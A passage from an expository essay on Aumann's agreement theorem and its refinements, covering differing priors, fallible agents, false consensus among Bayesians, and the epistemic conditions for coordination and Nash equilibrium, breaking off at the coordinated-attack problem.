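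In the die example, Ann gives 1/2 and Bob gives 1/3 whenever the roll is below 4, and as we saw, this event is common 2/3-belief after a roll of 1 or 2. The actual gap is 1/6, but the bound is 2/3, which is nearly useless. At *p* = 0.99, the bound is 0.02.

### When the priors differ

The proof uses a single prior P for both agents. Rosa and Lena know only what the expert's letter says about their inherited painting, but Rosa gives it a 90% chance of being genuine and Lena gives it 20%, so their priors differ. Rosa would say 90% whether the painting was genuine or a copy, so Lena learns nothing about it from hearing her estimate, and Rosa likewise learns nothing from Lena's. Their disagreement is common knowledge, and Bayes' rule gives neither of them a reason to change her estimate.

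New evidence may not end the dispute. Suppose a laboratory finds a pigment in the painting that is twice as likely to turn up in a genuine work as in a copy. Rosa's odds that the painting is genuine double from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%, while Lena's double from 1:4 to 1:2, or about 33%.

A dealer could make €50 from the sisters whether or not the painting is genuine. He pays Lena €30 for a promise of €100 if it is genuine, and sells Rosa the same promise for €80. As Lederman explains in his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Yossi Feinberg proved in 2000 that, under certain conditions, a group's beliefs can come from a common prior if and only if no outsider can guarantee a profit by trading with them in this way. This explains what a common prior is without imagining a time before anyone had any information. The dealer's profit doesn't show that the sisters are irrational, since each of them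 expects to gain €10 from her deal.

Aaronson argues for common priors by asking what made two people's priors differ. The answer may be a career, a group of friends or a kindergarten teacher. But the two had the same prior before that influence took effect, so the difference comes from experience and belongs in their posteriors. If we go back far enough, only genes are left to explain the difference, and people have reason to doubt an opinion that they would have reversed with different genes.

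This argument assumes that the two people had the same prior before the first influence, which is the point in dispute. A person also doesn't observe her genes and then condition on them, though they may affect how she weighs everything she observes later. The question about genes is harder to dismiss than the argument. If Lena thinks her sceptical temperament has nothing to do with being right about paintings, it's hard to see why she should trust it over Rosa's optimism.

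Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two people, and does not expect an AI system to share one with everybody it works with. He proves that on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough for two agents without a common prior to agree on one task, where D is the number of possible states of the task. Aaronson's bound does not depend on D. A task that takes thirty yes-or-no facts to describe has about a billion states, so even a number of messages proportional to D soon becomes impractical.

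With M tasks and N agents, the bound grows to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), and agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further, exponential slowdowns. Nayebi also derives a lower bound and concludes that no procedure can reach agreement efficiently when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. These results assume that the agents want to agree. A lemma in the paper shows that such agents can find a common prior with high probability, however far apart they start. Rosa and Lena have no evidence left to exchange, so they would need that step to agree, but either could follow Bayes' rule without taking it.

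In 1995, Stephen Morris used the theorem to argue against common priors. If people had a common prior, they could never disagree in public, yet people who seem rational do so all the time. A theory that assumes a common prior will therefore fail to explain much of what they do. His argument works only if the theorem's other assumptions hold, and both Collins and Lederman dispute them.

### Agents who may be mistaken

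Aumann's agents have knowledge, so they never rule out the actual state. Collins, in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that rational people sometimes rule it out, because some of the information they receive is false. He calls a state a blindspot for an agent if, in that state, she would be certain that it was not the actual one. A woman can coherently think that her neighbour is wrong about whether it is raining, but not that she herself is wrong about it now.

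Collins proves a version of the theorem for common belief. It assumes that each agent's prior gives zero probability to her own blindspots, since otherwise she would think it possible that she will later become certain of something false. But if two agents also share a prior, each must give zero probability to the other's blindspots too. Each is then certain from the start that the other will never become certain of something false, and nobody has a reason to be so certain about someone else. Collins concludes that the theorem, "though perfectly correct, is vacuous".

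His example has three states, which can be pictured as three drawers that might hold a key. Ida thinks the drawers are equally likely. Jon is certain that the key isn't in the bottom drawer because nobody uses it, and he would be just as certain if the key were there. Ida gives the top drawer a probability of 1/3 and Jon gives it 1/2, and both figures are common belief. Ida keeps her estimate because she learns nothing about where the key is from Jon's certainty. Jon keeps his because he thinks Ida is wrong to assign a third of her probability to an empty drawer.

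Collins reports Geanakoplos's suggestion that agents could update only on how things seem to them. Jon would then condition on "I can't remember anyone using that drawer", which is true even if his memory is poor. Collins answers that philosophers have never found a satisfactory way to get from how things seem to how things are. A Bayesian, however, makes this step with a prior. Jon's prior can give some probability to the drawer being in use despite what he remembers. He then never becomes certain that it is unused, and has no blindspot. Collins's charge is therefore sound only for people who treat fallible information as certain.

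Lederman questions a different step, the requirement that people give zero probability to their own blindspots. It rests on Reflection, the principle that a person should already hold the opinions she expects to hold later. The principle fails when she expects to be misled. Someone who knows that after four drinks she will be certain she can drive should not be certain of it now. Without Reflection, Jon and Ida could share a prior that gives each drawer a probability of 1/3 and still disagree, because Jon would end up certain that the bottom one is empty.

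Agreement theorems can hold even when agents have mistaken beliefs. Another chapter of the thesis, *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, cites examples by Bonanno and Nehring (1999) and Hellman (2012), in which agents know exactly what they believe but may be wrong about the world.

### What else must be common knowledge

Lederman thinks Morris's argument fails even for people who never make a mistake. If an assumption holds in every state of a model, the agents in the model commonly know that it holds. The usual argument for common priors is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same opinions, but this gives no reason to think that they commonly know that they have common priors.

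Lederman finds that Aumann's proof assumes the agents have common knowledge of four things: which prior they share, that everyone follows Bayes' rule, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. For each assumption, he constructs a case in which two people disagree despite having a common prior and common knowledge of their posteriors.

A die roll shows why the theorem has to assume that agents follow Bayes' rule. Arnheim learns whether the roll is 1 to 3 or 4 to 6, and Diotima learns whether it is 1 to 2 or 3 to 6. Each then gives a probability that the roll is 1 or 6. Arnheim says 1/3 in either case. Diotima says 1/2 if she learns "1 to 2". If she learned "3 to 6", the correct answer would be 1/4, but she would mistakenly say 1/2 again. All this is common knowledge. If the roll is 1, both apply Bayes' rule correctly. But because Diotima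 would have said 1/2 in any case, Arnheim can't infer from her answer that the roll is 1 or 2, and they remain at 1/3 and 1/2.

Leo and Ulrich always have the same prior, and they commonly know this, but there are two priors it might be.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior they share in states 1 to 4 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Prior they share in states 5 to 7 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

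Leo learns whether the state is 1 to 4 or 5 to 7, and Ulrich learns whether it is 1 to 2 or 3 to 7. For the event {1, 3, 7}, Leo's posterior is 2/3 at every state and Ulrich's is 1/2. In state 3, for example, Leo divides his prior for {1, 3}, 3/10, by his prior for 1 to 4, 9/20. Ulrich divides his prior for {3, 7}, 2/5, by his prior for 3 to 7, 4/5. The proof fails here because Leo and Ulrich have different priors, so they don't share a single set of weights for adding up the cells.

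The case about knowing what one knows involves blurred vision. An eight-sided die determines what Clarisse sees. Six results show her a distant rectangle, four with extreme dimensions and two in between. When she sees an extreme one, she can't rule out one of the middle ones. When she sees a middle one, she can't rule out the other middle one or two of the extremes. The other two results show her a card saying that the choice lay between one extreme and one middle rectangle. Whatever happens, she gives "extreme" a probability of 1/2. Walter, who faces the other way, gives it 5/8, because five of the eight results count as extreme. Clarisse's groups of possibilities overlap, so adding them up counts the middle rectangles more often than the extreme ones, rather than counting each state once.

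The example of Ida and Jon illustrates the assumption about falsehoods. If the key is in the top drawer, everything they are certain of is true, but they still disagree because Ida thinks Jon could be wrong.

Aumann acknowledged in 1998 that his theorem requires common knowledge that everyone follows Bayes' rule. A defender could add that these cases rely on coincidences. If Diotima's mistaken figure were 0.42 instead of 1/2, Arnheim could infer from her answer of 1/2 that the roll was 1 or 2, and he would agree with her. But people seldom announce exact probabilities. If they said only whether they thought the event was more than 40% likely, she would always say yes and he would always say no, and they would still disagree for any mistaken figure above 0.4. Jurors, who give only a verdict, are in a similar position. So a public disagreement is weak evidence that people have different priors,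 unless we have reason to think they trust each other's reasoning completely.

### Which opinions can be common knowledge

Aumann's theorem rules out common knowledge of unequal posteriors. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, ask when equal posteriors can be common knowledge. They fix which states each agent can tell apart and allow any common prior. They then look for events for which it could be common knowledge that both agents assign the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1.

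Two firms each make a profit or a loss, and each knows only its own result. If the prior gives 0.4 to each of the two states in which their results match and 0.1 to each of the other two, both firms give a match a probability of 80% in every state, and this is common knowledge. When firm 1 makes a profit, it knows that the event "firm 1 makes a loss and firm 2 a profit" hasn't happened, so its posterior for that event is 0. Only the full set of four states is common knowledge here, so a posterior can be common knowledge only if it is the same in all four, which for this event means it would have to be 0 in all of them.

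Two agents can have common knowledge of a shared probability between 0 and 1 for an event only if it is common knowledge that neither knows whether the event has happened. Lehrer and Samet prove that this condition is also sufficient when there are finitely many states, but not always when there are infinitely many. Suppose two firms' profits can each be any whole number, positive or negative, and the event is that firm 2 earns more than firm 1. It is common knowledge that neither firm can ever tell whether this has happened, yet no common prior lets them have common knowledge of a shared probability between 0 and 1.

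The general condition is that there must be a finite set of states at which the agents' ignorance is common knowledge and would remain so if someone announced that set. The firms can't meet this condition. In any finite set of states, firm 1 has a highest profit, say 12. If firm 1 earns 12 and still can't tell who is ahead after the announcement, the set must include a state in which firm 1 earns 12 and firm 2 earns more, say 15. But in that state, firm 2 knows from the announcement that firm 1 earns at most 12, so it knows that it is ahead. Limiting profits to a finite range doesn't help, because if firm 1 earns the highest possible profit, it knows that firm 2 isn't ahead.

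The two firms can agree on how likely it is that they earn exactly the same. If the prior is spread evenly over the four states in which each firm earns 0 or 1, both give equal profits a probability of 1/2, and this is common knowledge. If two firms with a common prior compared estimates of who earns more, they would never settle on 60%, however long they continued. If they reach a point where neither has anything left to learn, both are certain who earns more.

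## When common knowledge of opinions leaves information unpooled

In the conversation about nine states, Ann and Bob settled on 1/3. They would have reached the same figure by telling each other exactly what they had seen, since that also narrows the states down to 1, 2 and 3. But Aumann's theorem guarantees only that their posteriors will be equal. Their common posterior may differ from the pooled posterior, which is the probability they would hold if each also had the other's information.

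Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and a friend asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Whatever Ann sees, Bob's coin has an even chance of matching hers, so she says 1/2, and Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Each could have predicted the other's answer before the toss, so both answers are common knowledge before anyone speaks. Yet if they showed each other the coins, they would both change their answer to 1 if the coins matched and 0 if they didn't.

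*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses this case to introduce false consensus, in which agents have common knowledge that they share a posterior, but pooling their information would give a different one. Further talk about their opinions won't help Ann and Bob, because Ann would say 1/2 in all four states, so her announcement rules out none of them. Lehrer and Samet's two firms were in the same position when they agreed on an 80% chance that their results matched, and they could have settled the question by showing each other their results.

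### Two glimpses of the same card

Now suppose the friend hides a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann and Bob each glimpse it, and each glimpse is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both see red, so each gives red a probability of 0.7.

The pooled posterior is higher, at about 0.845. A glimpse of red is 7/3 times as likely if the card is red as if it is black, so two such glimpses turn even odds into 49:9, or a probability of 49/58.

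Ann and Bob can pool their information by announcing their opinions. When Ann says 0.7, Bob can tell that she saw red, because she would have said 0.3 if she had seen black. He combines her glimpse with his own and says 0.845. Ann can then tell that he saw red too, since he would otherwise have said 0.5, and she moves to 0.845 as well. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that one round of exact announcements pools all the agents' information when their signals are independent given the answer. Each speaker multiplies the odds announced so far by the odds from her own signal, so the last speaker's figure reflects every signal.

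Ann and Bob both started at 0.7 by coincidence, and neither knew they agreed. After seeing red, Ann gave Bob only a 58% chance of having seen red too. Announcing their opinions gave each of them new evidence, so they couldn't stay at 0.7. With the two coins, the agreement at 1/2 was common knowledge from the start because neither person's opinion depended on what they saw.

### Substitutes and complements

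We can measure what a signal is worth by how much it reduces uncertainty. If someone gives "yes" a probability of *p*, her uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit at *p* = 1/2, about 0.88 bits at *p* = 0.7, and zero when she is certain. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing a signal reduces it.

| Value in bits | Two coins | Two glimpses of the card |
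|---|---|---|
| Ann's signal alone | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bob's signal, to someone who knows Ann's | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both signals together | 1 | 0.22 |

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, like two umbrellas, and complements if it makes the other more valuable, like a lock and its key. The glimpses are substitutes and the coins are complements. Kong and Schoenebeck use narrower definitions from earlier work on prediction markets by Yiling Chen and colleagues. Under these, the agents' signals are substitutes if they are independent given the answer, and complements if they are independent when the answer is unknown.

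The two kinds of independence are easy to confuse. The coins are independent, but anyone who learns that they match can work out how one landed from how the other did. Ann's and Bob's glimpses tend to match because they are of the same card, but once the card's colour is known, Ann's glimpse doesn't help predict Bob's.

### Why substitutes rule out false consensus

Let A and B be Ann's and Bob's signals and W the answer. I(A; W) is the mutual information between A and W, and I(A; W | B) is what remains of it for someone who already knows B. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof starts from an identity:

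I(A; W) − I(A; W | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | W).

The left side is how much less Ann's signal is worth to someone who already knows Bob's. If the signals are independent given the answer, the last term on the right is zero. The term before it can't be negative, so in that case knowing Bob's signal never makes Ann's worth more, and the two together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. Both sides come to about 0.02 bits for the glimpses and −1 bit for the coins.

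This stays true during a conversation. Ann's announcement depends only on her signal and on what the two have already said, so it rules out some of her possible signals but leaves her signal independent of Bob's, given the answer.

Once the posteriors are common knowledge, an outsider who shares the prior and knows only what is common knowledge holds the same posterior. Learning either Ann's or Bob's signal alone would therefore not change the outsider's opinion, so each adds nothing to what is already public. If the signals are substitutes, they also add nothing together, so the shared posterior is already the one that pooling would produce. In the coin example, each signal alone also adds nothing, but the two together add one bit of information.

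The theorem also covers approximate agreement. If each of *n* agents has private information worth at most ε bits beyond what the group has said, the group as a whole is missing at most *n*ε bits. For five agents with 0.01 bits each, that is 0.05 bits. The agents don't have to announce exact probabilities. They could say only whether their estimate is well above the outsider's, well below it or close to it. But the theorem assumes that little private information is left, and some conversations never reach that point. Kong and Schoenebeck mention agents who announce nothing useful.

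A market can give people a reason to withhold complementary information. In one kind of prediction market, each trader replaces the current probability with her own. She earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability it had before her trade. Kong and Schoenebeck show that her expected earnings equal the information she adds. Suppose Ann may trade both before and after Bob. In the card example, she expects to earn 0.12 bits if she reveals her glimpse at once and 0.10 if she waits. In the coin example, she earns nothing by revealing her coin first, but if she waits until Bob has revealed his, she earns the full bit and he earns nothing.

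Even this relies on Bob saying what his coin shows. He would set the price at 1/2 whether it shows heads or tails, so Kong and Schoenebeck have to assume that traders announce their signals along with their prices. If traders announced only prices, the price would stay at 1/2.

### Rectangle substitutes

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently proved a similar result from a condition about the value of information. They measure error as the squared distance between an estimate and the true quantity. "Accuracy" in their title means closeness to the pooled estimate, which can be wrong. If Ann and Bob have both glimpsed red, for example, the card is still black about 15% of the time.

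An outsider, Charlie, hears everything Ann and Bob say but has no signal of his own. At any point in the conversation, what he has heard narrows Ann's signal to some set S and Bob's to some set T, and this pair of sets is called a rectangle. The signals are rectangle substitutes if, for every possible S and T, learning Ann's exact signal would reduce Bob's expected squared error by no more than it would reduce Charlie's. The coins don't meet this condition, because learning Ann's coin reduces Bob's expected squared error by 1/4 and doesn't reduce Charlie's at all.

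Another of their examples shows that checking the condition before the conversation starts isn't enough. Ann and Bob both watch a coin toss, and then each receives a private slip marked 0 or 1. The slips match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. Asked how likely the slips are to match, both say 90% after heads and 10% after tails. These answers are common knowledge, but the pooled posterior is 0 or 1. Before the toss, the signals count as substitutes, because most of the value of each comes from the toss, which both people see. After heads, Charlie would learn nothing about the match from Bob's slip alone but could settle the question with both slips, so the rectangle condition fails.

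Frongillo and colleagues prove that if Ann and Bob's signals are rectangle substitutes and the mean squared gap between their estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate's mean squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound holds however the two came to agree.

The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals, with the boundaries placed so that Ann's and Bob's estimates seldom fall on opposite sides of one. If Bob is told which interval contains Ann's estimate, he learns little, because he could usually have guessed it from his own. If he is then told the rest of her signal, the rectangle condition implies that he learns no more from it than someone who knows only the interval would. That person would learn little, because the signal moves the estimate only within a short interval. Since Bob learns little from either step, his estimate was already close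 to the pooled one.

The bound is weak in practice. It guarantees a typical error of at most 0.1 only if Ann and Bob's estimates typically lie within about 0.00006 of each other. Under the same condition, they can get the same guarantee more simply by exchanging their initial estimates once, rounded to the nearest 0.1. Frongillo and colleagues also show that near-agreement lasts when the condition holds, whereas in general people can nearly agree for a long time and then suddenly disagree.

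They call their condition "quite strong" and prove a version for signals that only nearly meet it. If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the error bound rises by δ.

Independence given the answer doesn't guarantee rectangle substitutes when error is measured by squared distance. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and two tests, independent given a person's true condition, are each right 90% of the time. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 8%, and a second raises it to 45%. On average, the second test reduces the squared error more than four times as much as the first. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem still applies, so two doctors with one result each would pool all their information by announcing their exact posteriors. Frongillo and colleagues also extend their theorem to other measures of error. With one of these, which is based on bits, independence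 given the answer is enough to guarantee rectangle substitutes.

### Groups with independent signals

Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, had already proved an exact result for groups of any finite size. The agents are Bayesians with a common prior that gives each of two possible answers a probability of 1/2. Given the answer, their signals are independent and come from the same distribution, which differs between the two answers. If the agents communicate in any way they like until their posteriors are common knowledge, their shared posterior is exactly the one they would reach by pooling their signals.

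In a later survey, *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) specify that each agent knows at least her own signal and at most what the group's signals jointly contain. They also require the agents to agree with probability 1, which excludes a lucky match like the two glimpses of red. The signals don't all have to come from the same distribution, because essentially the same proof works without that assumption.

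The proof gives each signal a weight, the logarithm of the odds it implies. Because the signals are independent given the answer, the pooled posterior depends only on the total weight and rises with it. In all the cases where the agents agree on some figure, say 0.6, each agent knows the weight of her own signal and still says 0.6, so the pooled posterior must average 0.6 across these cases whatever her weight is. The pooled posterior is therefore uncorrelated with each agent's weight, and so with the total. But because it rises with the total, the two would be positively correlated if the total varied. The total must therefore be the same in all these cases, so the pooled posterior is always 0.6.

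If people's signals are independent given the answer, the chance that the agreed answer is wrong shrinks exponentially as the group grows, but otherwise adding people may not reduce it at all. Suppose a hundred people each toss a coin, see only their own result, and are asked for the probability that the total number of heads is odd. Everyone says 1/2, and this is common knowledge. Even if ninety-nine of them showed one another their coins, they would still say 1/2.

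Mossel and colleagues also consider signals whose weights are merely uncorrelated given the answer. The group's agreed answer is then wrong with probability at most 4D/(*n* + D), where *n* is the size of the group and D measures how noisy the signals are. The agents may still leave some information unused. In one example, each agent holds two digits. The first digits together would settle the question, but the agents share only the second, noisier ones. Their probability of reaching the right answer approaches 1 as the group grows, although pooling both digits would have made them certain.

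Agreement about what to do is weaker than agreement on a probability. Suppose a hundred agents, called the Senate, pool their signals, each of which is right two thirds of the time, and everyone else learns only which answer the Senate favours. The others all follow the Senate, since it is much more reliable than a single signal. They would still follow a panel of five, which would be wrong 21% of the time, even if millions of outsiders had signals of their own. Everyone's choice is common knowledge, but their probabilities differ, because each outsider's own signal makes her more or less confident in the panel. Mossel and colleagues prove that this failure can't happen in large groups if signals can be arbitrarily strong. Some outsiders would then have strong enough evidence to go against the panel.

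### How realistic the conditions are

Signals are rarely fully independent given the answer, because people share sources of error. Two doctors who examine the same blurred X-ray may both mistake a shadow for a fracture. Shared evidence does no harm if everyone knows exactly what it is. If Ann and Bob have both read a public report and their other evidence is independent given the answer, they can treat the report as part of the prior, and Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem still applies.

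People usually don't know how their evidence overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses a patient who takes five tests for the same disease. One test may tend to give a false positive whenever another does, while two others may complement each other by detecting different subtypes. The patient could work out the right probability by knowing all these relationships, but the data may not be available. In his example, one person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive result is ten times as likely for someone who has it, so one positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 9%. If the second test only repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability should stay at about 1%.

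Two doctors who wrongly treated the tests as independent would agree on 9%. Their mistake is in the prior, which the theorems in this section take as given. Their agreement isn't a false consensus, because they have already pooled both results.

Two pieces of information are complements when the answer depends on how they fit together. For example, whether a valve will burst depends on how much pressure it can withstand, which an engineer knows, and on the pressure in the pipe, which an operator knows. But complements don't always lead to false consensus. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two switches are both on, and Ann and Bob each know the position of one. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. Ann will say the probability of the alarm sounding is 1/2 if her switch is on and 0 if it is off, so Bob can work out its position from her answer. The operator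 could also learn something from the engineer's opinion, because she would be more worried about a weak valve.

The two-coin case depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann gives a match a probability of 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so Bob can infer her coin from her announcement. This kind of false consensus is therefore fragile among agents who announce exact probabilities and know precisely how to interpret them. But people round, and if Ann and Bob both say "about fifty-fifty", neither learns the other's coin, just as with fair coins. Mossel and Tamuz think that models of this sort have "very limited implication towards real life" and treat them as allegories at most.

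### What to exchange instead of opinions

Ann and Bob could settle the question about their coins with a single word, "heads" or "tails", but evidence can rarely be shared so briefly. Frongillo and colleagues describe an expert in the history of the economy and an expert in current monetary policy who both want to predict next year's unemployment rate. The two could reach the pooled estimate by telling each other everything they had ever learned, but this would take years.

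Agents can share more than a single probability without sharing everything they know. They can exchange opinions on narrower questions, chosen so that the answers depend on what each has seen. For example, an engineer can state the pressure at which she expects a valve to fail, which is far more useful to the operator than her probability that it will burst. Agents can also exchange conditional opinions. Suppose Ann and Bob have each tossed a coin and seen only their own. If Ann says, "If yours is heads, I'm certain they match," Bob learns that hers is heads.

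## What players must know about each other to coordinate

Two people who want to meet need to share little of what they know about the world. Any place will do if both go there, so each only has to be right about where the other will go. In an example from Schelling, a couple, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Liz and Robert, try to find each other in a department store. If the store has four floors and they meet whenever they search the same one, there is an equilibrium for each floor in which both search it. Economists call this a game of pure coordination because both players always get the same payoff.

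Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, so he also needs to be confident about her confidence, and so on. This reasoning applies equally to the third floor, so it gives them no reason to choose the second. Schelling suggested that each of them looks for a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. Such a place is a focal point, an option that stands out, so that people who cannot communicate expect each other to choose it. It can stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, as Maine did after the professor told her class where she grew up.

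Sbardolini (2024) notes in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* that ants and bacteria coordinate on whatever is salient without reasoning about one another, and that humans may sometimes do so too.

If Liz and Robert have always met on the second floor, they may have a convention in Lewis's sense. They follow one of several equilibria because they have common knowledge of the game, of their rationality and of their intention to follow this equilibrium. Driving on the left is also a convention. Drivers keep left because they expect others to, and would keep right if they expected that instead. They don't need to know why their country chose the left, and they would coordinate just as well if they all believed the same false explanation.

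### When conjectures form an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger ask what players must know for an equilibrium to result. In the easiest case, each player knows what the others will do. If they are all rational, meaning that each maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, their choices are best responses to each other and so form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know that the others are rational, or that the others know anything.

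Usually players are less sure of each other's choices. In the game of matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Rowena wins a point if the coins match, and Colin wins one if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by turning the coin over. The only equilibrium is in mixed actions, which assign probabilities to choices, and it has each player assigning 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails. Game theorists traditionally took this to mean that players randomise. Aumann and Brandenburger adopt a newer view, in which Rowena makes a definite choice and the 1/2 is Colin's conjecture about it.

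Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, with two players, mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of both players' rationality and of both conjectures (each player's probabilities for the other's choices) is enough for the conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose heads. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so heads must be a best response to her conjecture. Otherwise he would be certain that she won't choose it. The same holds for every choice that either player considers possible for the other. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other conjecture, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

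For example, under these conditions Rowena can't think there is a 60% chance that Colin will choose heads. If she did, she would choose heads. Colin, who knows her conjecture, would be certain of this and choose tails. But Rowena knows he is certain that she will choose heads, so she would be certain that he will choose tails, which contradicts her 60% estimate for heads.

This proof doesn't use common knowledge, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves, had earlier written as if equilibrium depended on it. Knowledge of another person's conjecture is still a demanding assumption. To illustrate how someone could have it, they describe a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of this story.

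An equilibrium in conjectures may leave people uncoordinated. Suppose the professor's class has only two students, and each expects the other to write Maine or Vermont with equal probability. If both know this, their conjectures form an equilibrium, but the two names will match only half the time. To win reliably, both students must give the same name a probability close to 1, and the theorem doesn't explain how they could come to do so.

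The players also do not have to be right about the outside world. In this theorem, knowing something means giving it probability 1, and a player's payoff can be what she expects to get rather than what she will get. The two friends who meet at the closed swimming pool can therefore satisfy every condition.

### Why three players need more

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third. A player may also believe that the other two players' choices are linked. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form an equilibrium if the players have a common prior, mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality, and common knowledge of the conjectures.

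Their main counterexample adds Matt, who can bet that the pennies match. If he bets, he gets 3 when they match and nothing when they differ. If he declines, he gets 2 for certain. His choice doesn't affect Rowena or Colin. In a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are independent, so the coins match half the time. The bet is therefore worth 1.5 on average, and Matt should decline it.

But suppose Matt gives 3/8 to two heads, 3/8 to two tails and 1/8 to each of the other combinations. He then thinks a match is 75% likely, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. He still gives Rowena a 1/2 chance of heads, as Colin does, and Colin a 1/2 chance of heads, as Rowena does. The players are all rational and agree about each individual, but their conjectures don't form an equilibrium.

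Matt can come to this view even with a common prior. Suppose the game takes place in one of three rooms, with prior probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. In every room, all four combinations of coins are equally likely. Rowena and Colin know which room they are in, while Matt gets one of four messages.

| What Matt learns | His probability of a match | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, and the coins differ | 0 | declines |
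| Room 1 and they match, or room 2 and they differ | 3/4 | bets |
| Room 2 and they match, or room 3 and they differ | 3/4 | bets |
| Room 3, and the coins match | 1 | bets |

Suppose the room is 2 and the coins match. Rowena and Colin know that Matt has one of the two middle messages, and he assigns probability 3/4 to a match after either, so they know his conjecture. Matt can't tell whether the room is 2 or 3, but he knows their conjectures too, because in either room they would be sure that he will bet, and each would assign probability 1/2 to either side of the other's coin. In room 3, however, Rowena would think that he might be certain of a match, so he doesn't know that she knows his conjecture. With more rooms, the players can have mutual knowledge of the conjectures to any finite level, and Matt still makes a bet that he would decline in equilibrium.

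Common knowledge of the conjectures rules this out. If it is common knowledge that Rowena gives Colin's coin an even chance of being heads, she does so whether her own coin is heads or tails. Across all the states compatible with what is common knowledge, the two coins are therefore independent and match half the time. Matt's probability of a match is also the same in all these states, so it must be 1/2, by the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem. The argument needs the common prior. Without one, Matt could believe that the coins tend to match while Rowena and Colin believe that they don't, and all this could be common knowledge.

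These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can blunder into an equilibrium while knowing very little about each other.

### Knowing each other's strategies

Players may also know each other's strategies, the rules that fix what each player does after every possible course of events. If you know someone's strategy, you can learn more from watching what they do. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, point out that in most formal models, either agents know nobody else's strategy or all strategies are common knowledge. Their model instead lists who knows whose strategy, who knows that someone knows it, and so on, and any item can be included or left out.

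The cooperative card game Hanabi illustrates what players must know about each other to coordinate. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to lay down cards in order, starting with a 1, and may give only a few hints. In a simplified version, Dora sees that Emil, who plays next, has a 1, and that Finn, who plays after him, has a 2. She could tell Emil about his 1. But suppose her rule is to tell Emil when he has no 1, and otherwise to tell Finn about his 2. If Emil knows this rule, he can infer from her hint to Finn that he has a 1. Her single hint then lets Emil play his 1 and Finn play his 2.

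If Emil doesn't know the rule, he can't learn anything about his own hand from the hint to Finn. Dora also has to know that Emil knows the rule. Otherwise, she can't safely give the hint, even though he would understand it.

Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that no finite number of levels is enough for another task, in which two agents have to agree on a number. To agree, they must have common knowledge of the number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they tell each other their numbers over a reliable channel. The first agent then chooses the smaller number but doesn't announce it. Her choice is common knowledge if and only if her strategy is common knowledge.

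Each level of knowledge about the number requires the same level of knowledge about the strategy. If the second agent doesn't know that the first picks the smaller number, he can't rule out that she chose 1. If he does know, but she doesn't know that he knows, she can't know that he has worked out her choice. Conversely, if the strategy is common knowledge, so is the result of applying it to 0 and 1.

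This result depends on the second agent having no other way to learn the number. If the first agent could announce it openly, it would become common knowledge however she had chosen it. The theorem is about agents who must settle their rules in advance because they can't talk later.

Players sometimes do worse because they know so much about each other. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who need each other's help with the harvest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them Fiona and Alan. Fiona, who would have to help first, knows that Alan will have nothing to gain by helping her once his corn is in. So she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop. To predict that Alan won't help, she only has to know that he is rational and knows the payoffs. If the players take more turns, the first must also know what the second will know about him,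 so the number of levels of knowledge required grows with the length of the game.

### Coordinated attack

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose if he attacked alone. They can communicate only by sending messengers through enemy lines, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether his message has arrived, so the second sends a confirmation, but then the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived.

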